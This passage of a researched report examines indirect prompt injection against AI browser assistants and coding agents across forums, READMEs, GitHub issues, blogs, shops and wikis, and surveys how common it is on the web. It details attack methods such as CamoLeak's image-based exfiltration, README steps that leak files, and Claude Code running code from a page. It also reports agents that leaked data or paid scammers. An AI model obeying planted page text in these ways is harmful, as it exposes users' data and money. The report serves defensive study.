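ChatGPT had a similar weakness. It read web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that researchers got around this separation by making SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its output. ChatGPT followed them, so a comment on a popular article could have exposed the memories of anyone who asked for a summary. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* says that OpenAI fixed some of Tenable's findings in GPT-5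 while others remained.

### What a summary can do without other powers

An assistant that can only write text can still mislead the reader. Researchers have demonstrated several ways to cause this, and some have appeared on live websites.

The simplest harm is a false claim. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and in a GitHub gist, a short note that anyone with an account can publish. One assistant then told the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended a nonexistent company that could supposedly cut the cost of training AI a hundredfold. The planted text also included a harmless description of butterflies for the assistant to show if the user asked for a summary. The summary would therefore have looked harmless to a user who checked it, and the false answers would have come later in the conversation.

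Some live pages already contain hidden instructions to promote the site or its author. Sewani found a website whose footer hid a request that AI models credit its author by name and suggest contacting him for consulting. Another site used nearly transparent, one-pixel text to send readers to its own address. Planted instructions can also suppress a summary. One page hid a claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI models to answer questions about it, along with a request for a poem about corn. Sewani documented the text but did not measure how many assistants followed it.

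Scam links have worked in demonstrations. In a Tenable test described by SecurityWeek, the attacker left a comment on a blog. When the user asked for a summary, ChatGPT urged them to click a link to a phishing site, which imitates a trustworthy site to steal passwords. The link got past ChatGPT's safety check because it went through a forwarding address at Microsoft's Bing. In the HashJack demo, Copilot displayed a fake prompt to verify an account, according to IT Brew's *HashJack demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (2025).

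A phone number doesn't have to pass a link check. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an email with invisible text that affected the "Summarize this email" feature in Google's Workspace. Gemini's summary ended by warning that the user's password had been compromised and giving a number to call. That attack used an email rather than a web page, but IT Brew reports that HashJack also produced a phone scam in Gemini in Chrome. Google rated HashJack low severity and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behaviour)", according to Hackread's *HashJack Attack Uses URL ‘#’ to Control AI Browser Behavior*.

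Sewani's term "low-risk" fairly describes these harms compared with the theft of a mailbox, because each one needs a person to believe the summary, click or call. But someone who calls a fake support line can still lose as much as someone whose assistant leaks a login code. The summary also removes clues, such as a strange sender or an unfamiliar address, that might have made the person suspicious. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, includes omitted facts among the possible harms, and these are especially hard to notice without reading the original page.

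### Memory makes a summary last

A memory feature can let a misleading summary affect later conversations. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from the pages it had seen. Atlas and Gemini also mixed information from different websites.

An attacker could exploit this without planting any instructions. If one of the pages had contained the false statement that Alice likes monkeys, the assistant might have added monkeys to the list. In the researchers' example, an assistant might recognize a fake bank website as a scam during the visit but later give the user the site's false phone number, having lost track of where the number came from. Training a model to ignore instructions from web pages would not prevent this, because the page contains only a false statement.

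Planted instructions can also target a chatbot's memory directly, and businesses have tried this. Microsoft (2026) found 50 examples from 31 companies in 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent out similar links. Clicking one opened the user's chatbot with a prewritten request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. As in the Firefox case, the text reached the chatbot as if the user had written it. Free tools for making such buttons were available, and their makers advertised them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. Microsoft found that the attempts came from real businesses rather than criminals, and reported that their success varied by chatbot and over time.

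Microsoft also warns that this kind of promotion could make comment sections more dangerous. A chatbot that has stored a website as an authoritative source may also treat the comments strangers post there as authoritative. Deleting a malicious comment protects later readers, but it doesn't remove what an assistant has already saved from it.

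## Forum threads, code READMEs, blogs and other page types compared

The same assistant, with the same permissions, is riskier to use on some user-written pages than on others. Five questions help to explain the differences:

1. Who can write on the page?
2. What can a writer hide from readers?
3. What does the host filter or moderate?
4. Which accounts is the reader likely to be signed in to?
5. What does the reader do next?

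People can carry out a planted instruction even when their assistant can't, so the risk depends partly on what they do after reading the summary. Someone who summarizes an installation guide will probably start typing commands, while a person summarizing a thread about a film will probably move on to something else.

### Forum and social media threads

On most public forums, anyone with a free account can post a comment that appears immediately. Moderators usually review it later, often because a reader has reported it. This works poorly against planted instructions, since readers don't report text they haven't noticed. The comment also only needs to stay up until its target asks for a summary.

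When downvotes push a comment's score very low, Reddit collapses it, so most people don't see it. An assistant that works from the page's text may still receive the comment, just as it may receive text behind a spoiler tag.

Forum readers are often signed in to both the forum and an email account in the same browser, and the Comet demonstration relied on both logins. Social networks also keep private messages on the same site as public posts, as was the case in the Instagram leak.

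Readers act on a summary differently depending on the topic. Nora might buy the wrong sealant, but people visit technical support forums for settings to change and commands to run, so a bad summary there can do more damage, even if the assistant is read-only.

Some instructions planted in threads are meant to expose bots rather than to attack. Khodayari and colleagues found that people put them in forums and sign-up forms, typically asking any AI that reads the text to include a certain phrase in its answer. An odd, unrelated phrase in a summary may come from one of these tests.

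### READMEs normally contain instructions

A README usually explains how to install and run a program, so most of it is instructions. A request to upload a file would look strange in a thread about dishwashers, but in a README it looks like another setup step. The model can't leave the instructions out, because the user wants them summarized.

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to summarize the README for a free program that reads data from a leak sensor. Four of the five setup steps are genuine. In the other, she "registers" the sensor by uploading a folder that contains her saved passwords. Even an assistant that never obeys planted instructions could list all five steps, because that would be an accurate summary. Nora then runs the commands herself, in a terminal that can access her files. Restricting the assistant's permissions would not protect her, so READMEs are an important exception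 to the view that read-only summaries are low-risk.

On GitHub, the largest public code site, a project's maintainers control its README. Outsiders can only propose changes through a pull request, which a maintainer must accept, and this gives readers of well-run projects some protection. But anyone can start a project and write whatever they like in its README. Such a page is much like a stranger's website, except that it appears under GitHub's familiar name.

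A README's author can also hide text in several ways, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026). The author can put it in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub never displays. Other methods are to use invisible characters or to color a math formula to match the background. GitHub removes the styling code that would hide ordinary text, but package registries and documentation sites that republish the README may leave it in, so a planted sentence that is visible on GitHub could be invisible on those sites.

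Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, usually read a README's source and receive all of this text. A browser assistant may receive less. For example, Gemini in Chrome works from a snapshot that leaves out code comments.

Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most popular GitHub projects for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They also searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), pull requests and comments. They found 4 attacks in READMEs and 43 in issues and pull requests. That is roughly one attack per 500,000 READMEs and one per 3.3 million of the other items, though four cases are too few for a firm comparison.

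The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed the fake registration step in Nora's README. This gap is especially serious for READMEs, because an attacker who can disguise an attack as a setup step has little reason to hide the text.

### Five hundred altered READMEs

Kao, Li and colleagues tested visible attacks of this kind in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026). They collected 500 real READMEs from projects in five programming languages and added a plausible step to the setup or requirements section of each. The step sent a private file to a server they controlled. They gave the READMEs to Anthropic's computer-use agent, which could run commands, open files and use the internet. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server.

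The agent sent the data in up to 85% of runs. Direct commands worked best, while the agent more often skipped or refused steps phrased as suggestions. The programming language and the position of the added step made little difference.

Attackers could also put the instruction in a document that the README linked to. In small tests with seven runs per condition, the agent uploaded the file in six runs when the instruction was in the README itself, and in all seven when it was one or two links away. When it was four or five links away, the agent uploaded the file in three runs. Requests to email the file succeeded at most twice in seven runs, perhaps because training had made the model more cautious about email.

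The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is much older than the models in current products, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how a late-2026 assistant would behave. The researchers also tested four other old models in a simulation, where the models tried to use a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of runs.

The test of human readers doesn't depend on the model. Fifteen people, mostly graduate students in technical fields, each reviewed three altered READMEs for sentences that needed clarifying or removing. None identified the planted step as suspicious, although a few responses showed vague unease. The researchers deliberately didn't mention security, so people who were looking for an attack might have done better, but someone following a setup guide usually isn't looking for one.

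Automatic detectors had mixed results. A scanner that blocks code flagged 90% of the altered READMEs but also 90% of the harmless ones, because both contain commands. GPT-4o, asked simply whether a README was safe, flagged 90% of the altered files and none of the harmless ones, a better result than the paper's overall verdict on detectors suggests. But it flagged only 30% when the attack was in a linked document.

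Kao and colleagues recommend that agents trust documentation less than the user's requests, examine any step that sends files elsewhere, and ask the user before carrying it out. They also suggest letting agents follow only one level of links, but attacks one link away succeeded every time in their upload tests. Network restrictions look more promising. OpenDevin, another agent in the study, wrote the correct command for sending the file, but its sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) blocked the connection. None of these measures would help a person who copies the command from a summary into an unrestricted terminal.

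### Issues, pull requests and CamoLeak

Issues and pull requests are closer to forum threads, because anyone with a GitHub account can write them. But their readers have more to lose, since a developer reading a pull request is usually signed in to GitHub, often with access to an employer's private code.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub's website. In June 2025, a researcher at the company found that a request to explain a pull request could leak private code:

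1. The attacker submits a pull request with instructions in an HTML comment. GitHub notifies the project's owner but doesn't display the comment.
2. Another user asks Copilot Chat to explain the pull request. Copilot reads the comment and works with that user's permissions, which include access to private projects.
3. Copilot finds the text the attacker wants and writes an answer containing a series of invisible images, each standing for one character.
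4. The user's browser loads the images in order, and the requests that reach the attacker's server spell out the stolen text.

GitHub normally blocks images from outside addresses unless they go through its image service, Camo, which requires a signed address. The researcher had obtained signed addresses in advance for all the necessary characters. In demonstrations, the attack extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project, and Copilot also searched the victim's code for a cloud-service key.

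The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. GitHub's fix, in place by August 14, 2025, prevented Copilot Chat from displaying any images. This blocked the route by which data left, but the fix as described did not stop Copilot from obeying the comment. It also would not, by itself, stop a simpler version the researcher had built, in which the victim clicks a link containing the stolen data.

CamoLeak is relevant to browser assistants because the victim only asked for an explanation of a page. One important difference is that Copilot Chat was part of the site and had direct access to the user's private projects, while a browser assistant would need permission to open them in the signed-in session.

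### Filters that protect the host's own agent

GitHub has stronger protections for its Copilot cloud agent, which can write code and submit it for review. GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and user comments before passing them to the agent. It also withholds every comment by a user who doesn't have permission to change the project's code. The agent has restricted internet access, and a person must review its changes before they become part of the project.

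GitHub withholds strangers' comments only from its own agent. This is one of the few defenses based on who wrote a comment, which a model often can't judge from the page text. When a visitor asks a browser assistant to summarize the same issue, the assistant receives the visible comments of everyone who has posted there.

Removing HTML comments is also an incomplete defense. Orca Security got Copilot to answer like a pirate by adding one visible sentence to a feature request, and noted that an HTML comment could hide such a sentence from people. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) reports that GitHub already stripped HTML comments before Copilot read an issue. The testers used other GitHub formatting to hide their instructions, and Copilot produced a pull request with a backdoor, a concealed way into the program.

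Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers removed the HTML comments. But in issues and pull requests, they had searched only HTML comments for hidden attacks, so removing the comments was almost certain to remove the attacks.

Hosts can't simply reject every item with hidden text. Nakibly and Babo found 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments that contained it, even after filtering out routine markers from known software, and most of the hidden text was harmless. Projects use it for notes to contributors and, increasingly, for messages between their own AI agents. Searching for suspicious phrases doesn't work well either. When the researchers tried it on a month of GitHub activity, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, including many discussions of security.

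Attackers on GitHub often target the maintainers' agents rather than visitors. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step might publish it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted automations, describes a related danger, in which a script uses agent output that an attacker's text has influenced. A person who pastes a command from a summary into a terminal is using AI output in the same way.

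Other code sites have these problems too. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on working GitHub automations that used agents from four AI companies. Two of the attacks, which relied on configuration files, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

### A payment scam disguised as documentation

Criminals have already combined fake documentation with planted instructions. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. The site's creators included many search terms to attract people and AI agents looking for help with installation problems. They used off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines to tell agents that they needed a $3 license key to fix an error. The site accepted cards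 and cryptocurrency, and generated a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment.

The website belonged to the scammer, but GitHub helped make it look legitimate. Zscaler found a GitHub account with ten projects linking to similar websites. A summary of one of those projects' READMEs could repeat the link without containing any obvious falsehood.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. Four models (two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) paid in the sandbox, where no real money was at risk. Zscaler didn't show that any agent had paid outside the tests. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested.

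The site also targeted human developers, offering them the same fake key on the visible page. A read-only summarizer could not have paid, but it could have told its user that the library required a $3 license.

### A summary request that ran an attacker's code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run commands on a programmer's computer but is not a browser feature. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, September 1, 2026) reports that when security researcher Johann Rehberger asked the tool to summarize a web page he had prepared, it ran malicious code from the site in as many as 80% of trials.

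Rehberger's website rejected Claude's usual tool for reading pages, so Claude used a command-line program and received an archive of files. Claude refused to run a decoding program from the archive and wrote its own in Python. But the archive also contained a file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules. Claude's program loaded that file instead of the real module, which ran the attacker's code.

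The 80% figure comes from very few trials. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger himself warned against treating these numbers as a general success rate.

Claude Code was running in auto mode, which had become the default for many customers in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks each one so the user doesn't have to approve it. Each step in Rehberger's attack looked reasonable by itself. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command.

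Anthropic told Rehberger that the tool was working as designed and closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. By Crosley's account of the reply, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience with a best-effort classifier and doesn't expect it to catch determined attacks made up of harmless-looking steps. The company said real protection must come from isolating the tool from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access. Updates in early September narrowed what auto mode approves, but Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped this attack.

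Willison noted, with some skepticism, that Anthropic had previously publicized a commissioned test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Both results can be correct because the test used 72 fixed scenarios that did not include Rehberger's attack.

The attack may not count as prompt injection. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Training a model to ignore planted instructions might therefore have made no difference. A read-only summarizer would have been safe from this attack because it could not download the archive or run a program. Nora would still face a similar danger if a summary led her to download the files and run them herself.

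### Blogs: the author, the guest and the commenter

A blog's author can put anything on the page or in its code, and usually nobody else checks it, so hidden text is easy to plant. The reader has to rely on the author's honesty and the site's security.

Commenters have much less freedom. Blog software commonly limits them to a few kinds of formatting, and many blogs hold a newcomer's first comment until the owner approves it. Spam filters help block advertisements and suspicious links, but a planted instruction may contain neither. The risk is greater on an abandoned blog that still accepts comments. Tenable's phishing demonstration used a blog comment.

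Some blogs load comments from an outside service in an embedded frame. Assistants that don't read frames from other sites, such as Brave Leo, would probably miss all of those comments, including any planted ones.

A guest post puts a stranger's text where the blog author's would normally appear. An editor may read it before publication, which should catch a crude visible instruction. But if the guest supplies formatted text or code, an editor who reads only the finished page could miss a hidden one. Readers then trust the post as they trust the blog.

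Most people read blogs without signing in, so the accounts at risk are the ones they are signed in to on other sites. What readers do after reading a blog post is often harmless, but a programming tutorial poses the same problem as a README.

### Shops and job boards

A shopping page can include text from two outside sources, the seller who writes the listing and the customers who write the reviews. Some shops accept reviews only from people who bought the product, and large shops screen for fakes. But a planted instruction to praise a product could get past a filter because it resembles an ordinary enthusiastic review. Reviews usually allow little formatting, though many accept pictures. Sellers often have more control over layout, so they have more ways to hide text.

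Shoppers are often signed in to an account with a saved address and payment card, and their next step may be a purchase. A biased summary may be enough for an attacker who wants to sell something, even if the assistant can't take actions. If the assistant can place orders, it could buy the product without the shopper reading the reviews.

On job boards, employers write the postings and applicants respond with personal details. Khodayari and colleagues found far more planted instructions in hosted material such as job postings and marketplace listings than in comments, although the hosted examples came from only 25 websites. Some application systems contain instructions meant to reveal whether an AI filled in the form, such as a request to include a test phrase. An honest applicant who uses an assistant to summarize the posting could repeat that phrase and be mistaken for a bot.

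Job candidates can also use the attack against employers. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted a job candidate, aimed at the systems employers use to screen applicants. A recruiter who summarizes a candidate's web page should therefore be as cautious as the candidate.

### Wikis

Wikis let outsiders change the main text. Unlike a comment, a sentence planted in a wiki article looks like part of the article and has no byline. The edit history records who added it, but a summary doesn't normally include that history.

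How well a wiki removes such edits depends on how many people watch it. Wikipedia has volunteers and automated tools that look for vandalism, and it restricts editing on many contentious pages. A small wiki for a game or software may go unchecked for weeks. Wiki software often removes HTML comments from the finished page, but some wikis let editors style text, which gives them other ways to hide it.

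Most people read Wikipedia without an account and want only information, so the most likely harm from a read-only summary is that they believe something false. People may also run commands they find on a software wiki, as they do with a README. Usually only employees and invited partners can edit a company wiki, so it has fewer possible attackers, but its readers are signed in to workplace systems that may contain confidential data.

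### Ratings by page type

The ratings below compare how dangerous each page type is if someone targets it, not how often this happens. They are judgments, and those for shops, job boards and wikis are based more on how these sites work than on experiments. "Acting assistant" means an assistant working in a signed-in session.

| Page type | Read-only summarizer | Acting assistant | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
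| Forum or social media thread | Moderate | High | Anyone can post, and moderators usually act later. Replies and private messages can carry stolen data. |
| README of an unfamiliar project | High | High | The author controls the whole text, a malicious step looks normal, and the reader may run it. |
| README of an established project | Moderate | High | Maintainers review outside changes, but a step they miss can still reach a reader's terminal. |
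| Issue or pull request | Moderate | High | Anyone can write, readers may have access to private code, and GitHub's strictest filters cover only its own agent. |
| Blog post by a known author | Low | Moderate | The author has a reputation to protect, but a break-in would give an attacker full control. |
| Blog post by an unknown author | Moderate | High | Nobody checks the page, and the author can easily hide text. |
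| Guest post | Moderate | Moderate | An editor may check it, but readers give a stranger the trust they have in the blog. |
| Blog comments | Moderate | High | Formatting limits and approval help, but many blogs have little moderation. |
| Reviews and marketplace listings | Moderate | High | A biased summary can be enough to sell a product, and the shopper's account may allow purchases. |
| Job posting | Moderate | High | The applicant is about to send personal details, and an assistant could send them to a false employer. |
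| Wikipedia | Low | Moderate | Many people watch for bad edits, and readers rarely need to run or buy anything. |
| Small public wiki | Moderate | High | Planted text looks like the article itself and may remain for a long time. |
| Company wiki | Low | Moderate | Few outsiders can write there, but readers have access to confidential systems. |

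## How often planted instructions are found on public pages

The ratings by page type assume that someone has already chosen to attack the page. User-written pages could be easy to attack and still contain few of the web's planted instructions, so resolving the dispute also requires counting them. The best count is in an April 2026 paper by Khodayari and colleagues, which covers 1.2 billion web addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

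### One page in 124,000

The researchers collected phrases typical of planted instructions and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search terms, which matched 27,860 passages. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches and labeled groups of near-identical ones together. They accepted any match in an HTTP header (the data a server sends ahead of a page) because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

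Researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named web server, such as forum.example.com, and usually corresponds to one website.

At that rate, someone who summarizes ten pages a day would encounter an affected page about once every 34 years. A million such people would together encounter about 80 a day, which helps explain why browser makers worry about a problem most of their users will never notice.

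People don't pick pages at random from the archive, so these estimates won't match every reader's risk. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Rates were higher for job listing, shopping, web hosting and phone service sites, even among some of the more popular ones. A person who mostly reads large news sites therefore probably faces less risk than average, and a job seeker may face more.

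### The answer changes with the count

The same paper sorts the planted instructions by who put them there. Site operators planted about four fifths of them and commenters planted 1.8%. Others came from platform contributors, such as employers posting jobs. On these figures, planted comments like the stranger's comment 27 in Nora's thread are rare, with only 220 found in 1.2 billion pages.

Other ways of counting give different results. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, and the last column leaves out instructions in HTTP headers.

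| Who planted the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts | Instructions outside headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 (77.4%) | 179 (62.8%) | 4,323 (64.8%) |
| Platform contributors | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 (21.3%) | 25 (8.8%) | 2,124 (31.9%) |
| Commenters and posters | 220 (1.8%) | 127 (1.3%) | 81 (28.4%) | 220 (3.3%) |

An operator can change one server setting or page template and put the same instruction on every page of a site. Hosts where the operator had planted instructions averaged 42 affected pages, while hosts where commenters had done so averaged fewer than two, so counting instructions or pages gives a few operators a lot of weight. Counting hosts instead shows that commenters had planted instructions on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%.

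The operators put 5,408 of their instructions in headers, which a browser assistant normally doesn't receive when it summarizes a page. These instructions can still reach crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk for search engines and AI companies. If instructions in headers are excluded, contributors and commenters together supply about 35% of the planted instructions, and this is the fairest figure for someone who clicks a summary button.

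Even that figure may understate their share. Some of the remaining instructions are in code comments and metadata, which an assistant like Gemini in Chrome mostly doesn't receive either. Operators probably planted most of those, since guests can rarely edit those parts of a page, but Khodayari and colleagues did not report separately who wrote them.

The researchers suggest counting operators by host, because an operator makes one decision for a whole site, and contributors by page, because each may have written a single listing. This would give 179 operators and as many as 2,058 contributors, reversing the headline result. It probably overstates the number of contributors, because one employer can paste the same sentence into hundreds of job postings. In the researchers' wider collection, the same wording appeared on 1,463 pages across just two hosts, which looks like the work of a few people.

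These counts do not give the risk of opening a forum thread, because the researchers did not count how many of the 1.2 billion pages had comments. If about 1 page in 59 had them, a page with comments was as likely to contain an instruction planted by a commenter as an average page was to contain one planted by its operator. If fewer pages had comments, the risk from commenters on those pages was higher than the risk from operators on an average page. A forum's operator can also plant instructions, which adds to the risk from commenters.

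### What the instructions ask for

To study aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They had found these by searching for suspicious phrases, so the examples say nothing about how common planted instructions are. The wider collection contains 15,387 instructions, and one instruction can have several aims:

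| Aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a certain phrase in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite this page as the authority |
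| Obtain data | 13 | Reveal the AI's standing instructions or secret keys |

Most of the planted instructions are attempts by website owners to annoy or deter the AI systems that copy their work. The most common wording, used 3,504 times on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers. Only 13 instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, were requests for data. Nine of those were for the AI's own standing instructions, and the other four were for secrets such as access keys. The pages that the researchers searched contained almost nothing like the theft that Brave demonstrated on Reddit.

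Another 157 instructions contained commands, such as one to delete a database. An agent that runs programs could carry them out, but a browser assistant that only reads and writes text can't.

The 1,521 promotional instructions matter more to someone who wants a summary than their number suggests, because undeserved praise looks like any other summary. If a summary consists of random numbers, the user will see that it is broken and open the page instead. Among the promotional instructions, 1,040 promoted content or products, and 502 were demands for a positive review. The researchers did not break down aims by author, so it is unknown whether commenters plant promotional instructions more often than operators do.

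### Most are invisible, and many are old

About 87% of the instructions in the wider collection were invisible to readers. Most of those were in places that browsers never display. A further 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, and the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026 to check what a visitor would see. Page styling hid 2,703 of these instructions, and 236 were in plain view. The others had disappeared, or their pages would not load.

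The most common ways to hide instructions were text in nearly the same color as its background (2,397 cases), text underneath another element (1,860) and text outside the visible area (1,802). Many authors used several at once. Skimming a page before summarizing it would therefore catch few of these instructions. Skimming might catch more of the instructions left by commenters, who often can't style their text, but the researchers did not report visibility by author either.

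Many of the instructions had been there for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive and found a planted instruction in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. This doesn't look like a sudden wave of attacks. Listings and forms change more often, and the researchers mention deactivated listings as one reason 1,583 instructions had disappeared by January.

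In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks they had found in GitHub issues and pull requests, and 34 were still there unchanged. Eight had been deleted, seven of them along with the attacker's own projects. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Others had closed the issue, which marks it as dealt with but leaves its text online for any assistant to read.

### What security companies have seen

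Google also searched Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly editions each contain 2 to 3 billion pages, including blogs, forums and their comments. It looked for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review what remained. Google published the results in April 2026.

The company found much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues. Some instructions were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that told visiting assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Some site owners wanted summaries to include useful context, and others wanted to promote their business over its competitors. One page was written to send AI readers to a second page that never stops loading.

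Google counted instructions as malicious if they were meant to steal data, for example by having the AI gather credentials and email them to the attacker, or to destroy it, for example by having the AI delete the files on the user's computer. The company considered the destructive instructions unlikely to succeed, and it saw no significant use of the better theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Most of the attackers seemed to be individuals who were experimenting.

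In Google's sweep, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the only published trend for the open web, and it is hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute numbers. The rise could be from 10,000 cases to 13,200, or from 100 to 132, which a single operator could cause by adding an instruction to a large site. Google also did not report who wrote the instructions, so it is unclear whether commenters were behind any of the increase.

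Unit 42 was more alarmed, writing in March 2026 that attackers were already using planted instructions as a weapon. It relied on telemetry, the data its own systems collect. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Like Google, it published no totals, so these shares can't show how common the problem is.

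The difference in tone is partly due to how the two companies judge severity. Unit 42 rates an instruction by the harm it would do if it worked, so it puts an order to delete a database in its highest category. Google considers whether the order is likely to work and classifies similar ones as experiments and pranks. Google's approach is more informative for a person summarizing a page, although an instruction that fails against one assistant may work against another.

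In all thirteen live cases that Unit 42 describes, the people running the websites appear to have planted the instructions themselves. One operator tried to get AI agents to buy running shoes, another sought a donation, and a spa in Costa Rica sought only positive reviews. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. The scammers had also written the comments in the page's comment section. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a real ad-review system.

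Visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, far more than in the web crawl. The two figures measure different things because Unit 42's list of methods doesn't include HTTP headers, which held about half of Khodayari and colleagues' wider collection. Unit 42 also counts footer text as visible, though few people read footers.

Sewani examined ten live websites for Forcepoint and also concluded that attackers were using planted instructions in real attacks. The instructions again seem to come from site operators. One page contains instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had listed the same website a month earlier, so the two reports are not fully independent.

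Some of Sewani's cases also have more innocent explanations. An instruction to hand over a secret key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", which is what hackers call the hidden answer in a security puzzle, so the instruction may be part of one. The case Sewani considers most sophisticated has a label in the page's code that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as cover in case somebody inspects the code, but the instruction may really be a joke.

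Researchers also disagree about whether anyone is organizing this. Sewani found the same wording on several domains and took it as a sign of shared tools. Khodayari and colleagues saw much more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their collection, yet found no evidence of coordination. Copying is enough to explain the repetition, since website owners can paste a trick they like from someone else's page. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The payment scam that Zscaler described three months later came closer to such a campaign.

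### Places where contributors have something to gain

Commenters on a dishwasher forum rarely profit from misleading an AI, but contributors elsewhere may. Two studies of such places suggest that having a motive to plant instructions matters at least as much as being able to post them.

Nakibly and Babo found about 16 hidden messages to AI systems per million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, which is similar to the Common Crawl rate of about 10 planted instructions per million pages. But two thirds of the GitHub messages were notes from projects to their own AI agents, and only 2% were attacks. The rate of hidden messages on GitHub more than doubled between June and September 2026, mainly because these notes became more common, while attacks showed no clear trend.

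All 43 attacks were in the opening text of an issue or pull request, not in the comments. This is weak evidence that comments are safe, because the researchers had complete data for new issues and pull requests but only a partial archive of comments. Thirty of the attacks came from people other than the project's owner. They mostly targeted well-known projects, and 19 of the 43 were in projects belonging to six large technology companies.

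Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old. Comment 27 came from a day-old account, which might have warned a careful reader, but readers on GitHub would usually not have had that warning. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

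Planted text is far more common in resumes. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 1% of 196,682 real resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ contained hidden text intended to influence a screening system. The study used two detectors. One compares what a person would see on the page with the text that software extracts from the file. The other looks for tiny or camouflaged text and uses a language model to check whether it is an attempt at manipulation.

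The definition is broader than the one used for web pages. More than 90% of these resumes hid only data, such as skills the applicant wanted the software to notice, and no instruction to the AI. That leaves at most about 1 resume in 1,000 with an explicit instruction, which could still be more than a hundred times the rate for web pages.

Resumes aren't public pages, but job applicants resemble some of the people who post on public pages. They expect software to process their text, and they benefit directly if it rates them favorably. The same is true of marketplace sellers, which fits the higher rates of planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in shopping and job listings. A summary of product reviews may therefore deserve more suspicion than a summary of a hobby forum, even if anyone can post on both.

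### What the searches miss

The largest gap is social media. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawlers, so both large searches miss most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. These sites are among those where the most strangers post, and their readers are usually signed in. Google noted that people had observed planted instructions on social media and said it was reserving them for a separate study. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published that study. The 1.8% figure therefore covers only comments and posts on pages open to crawlers.

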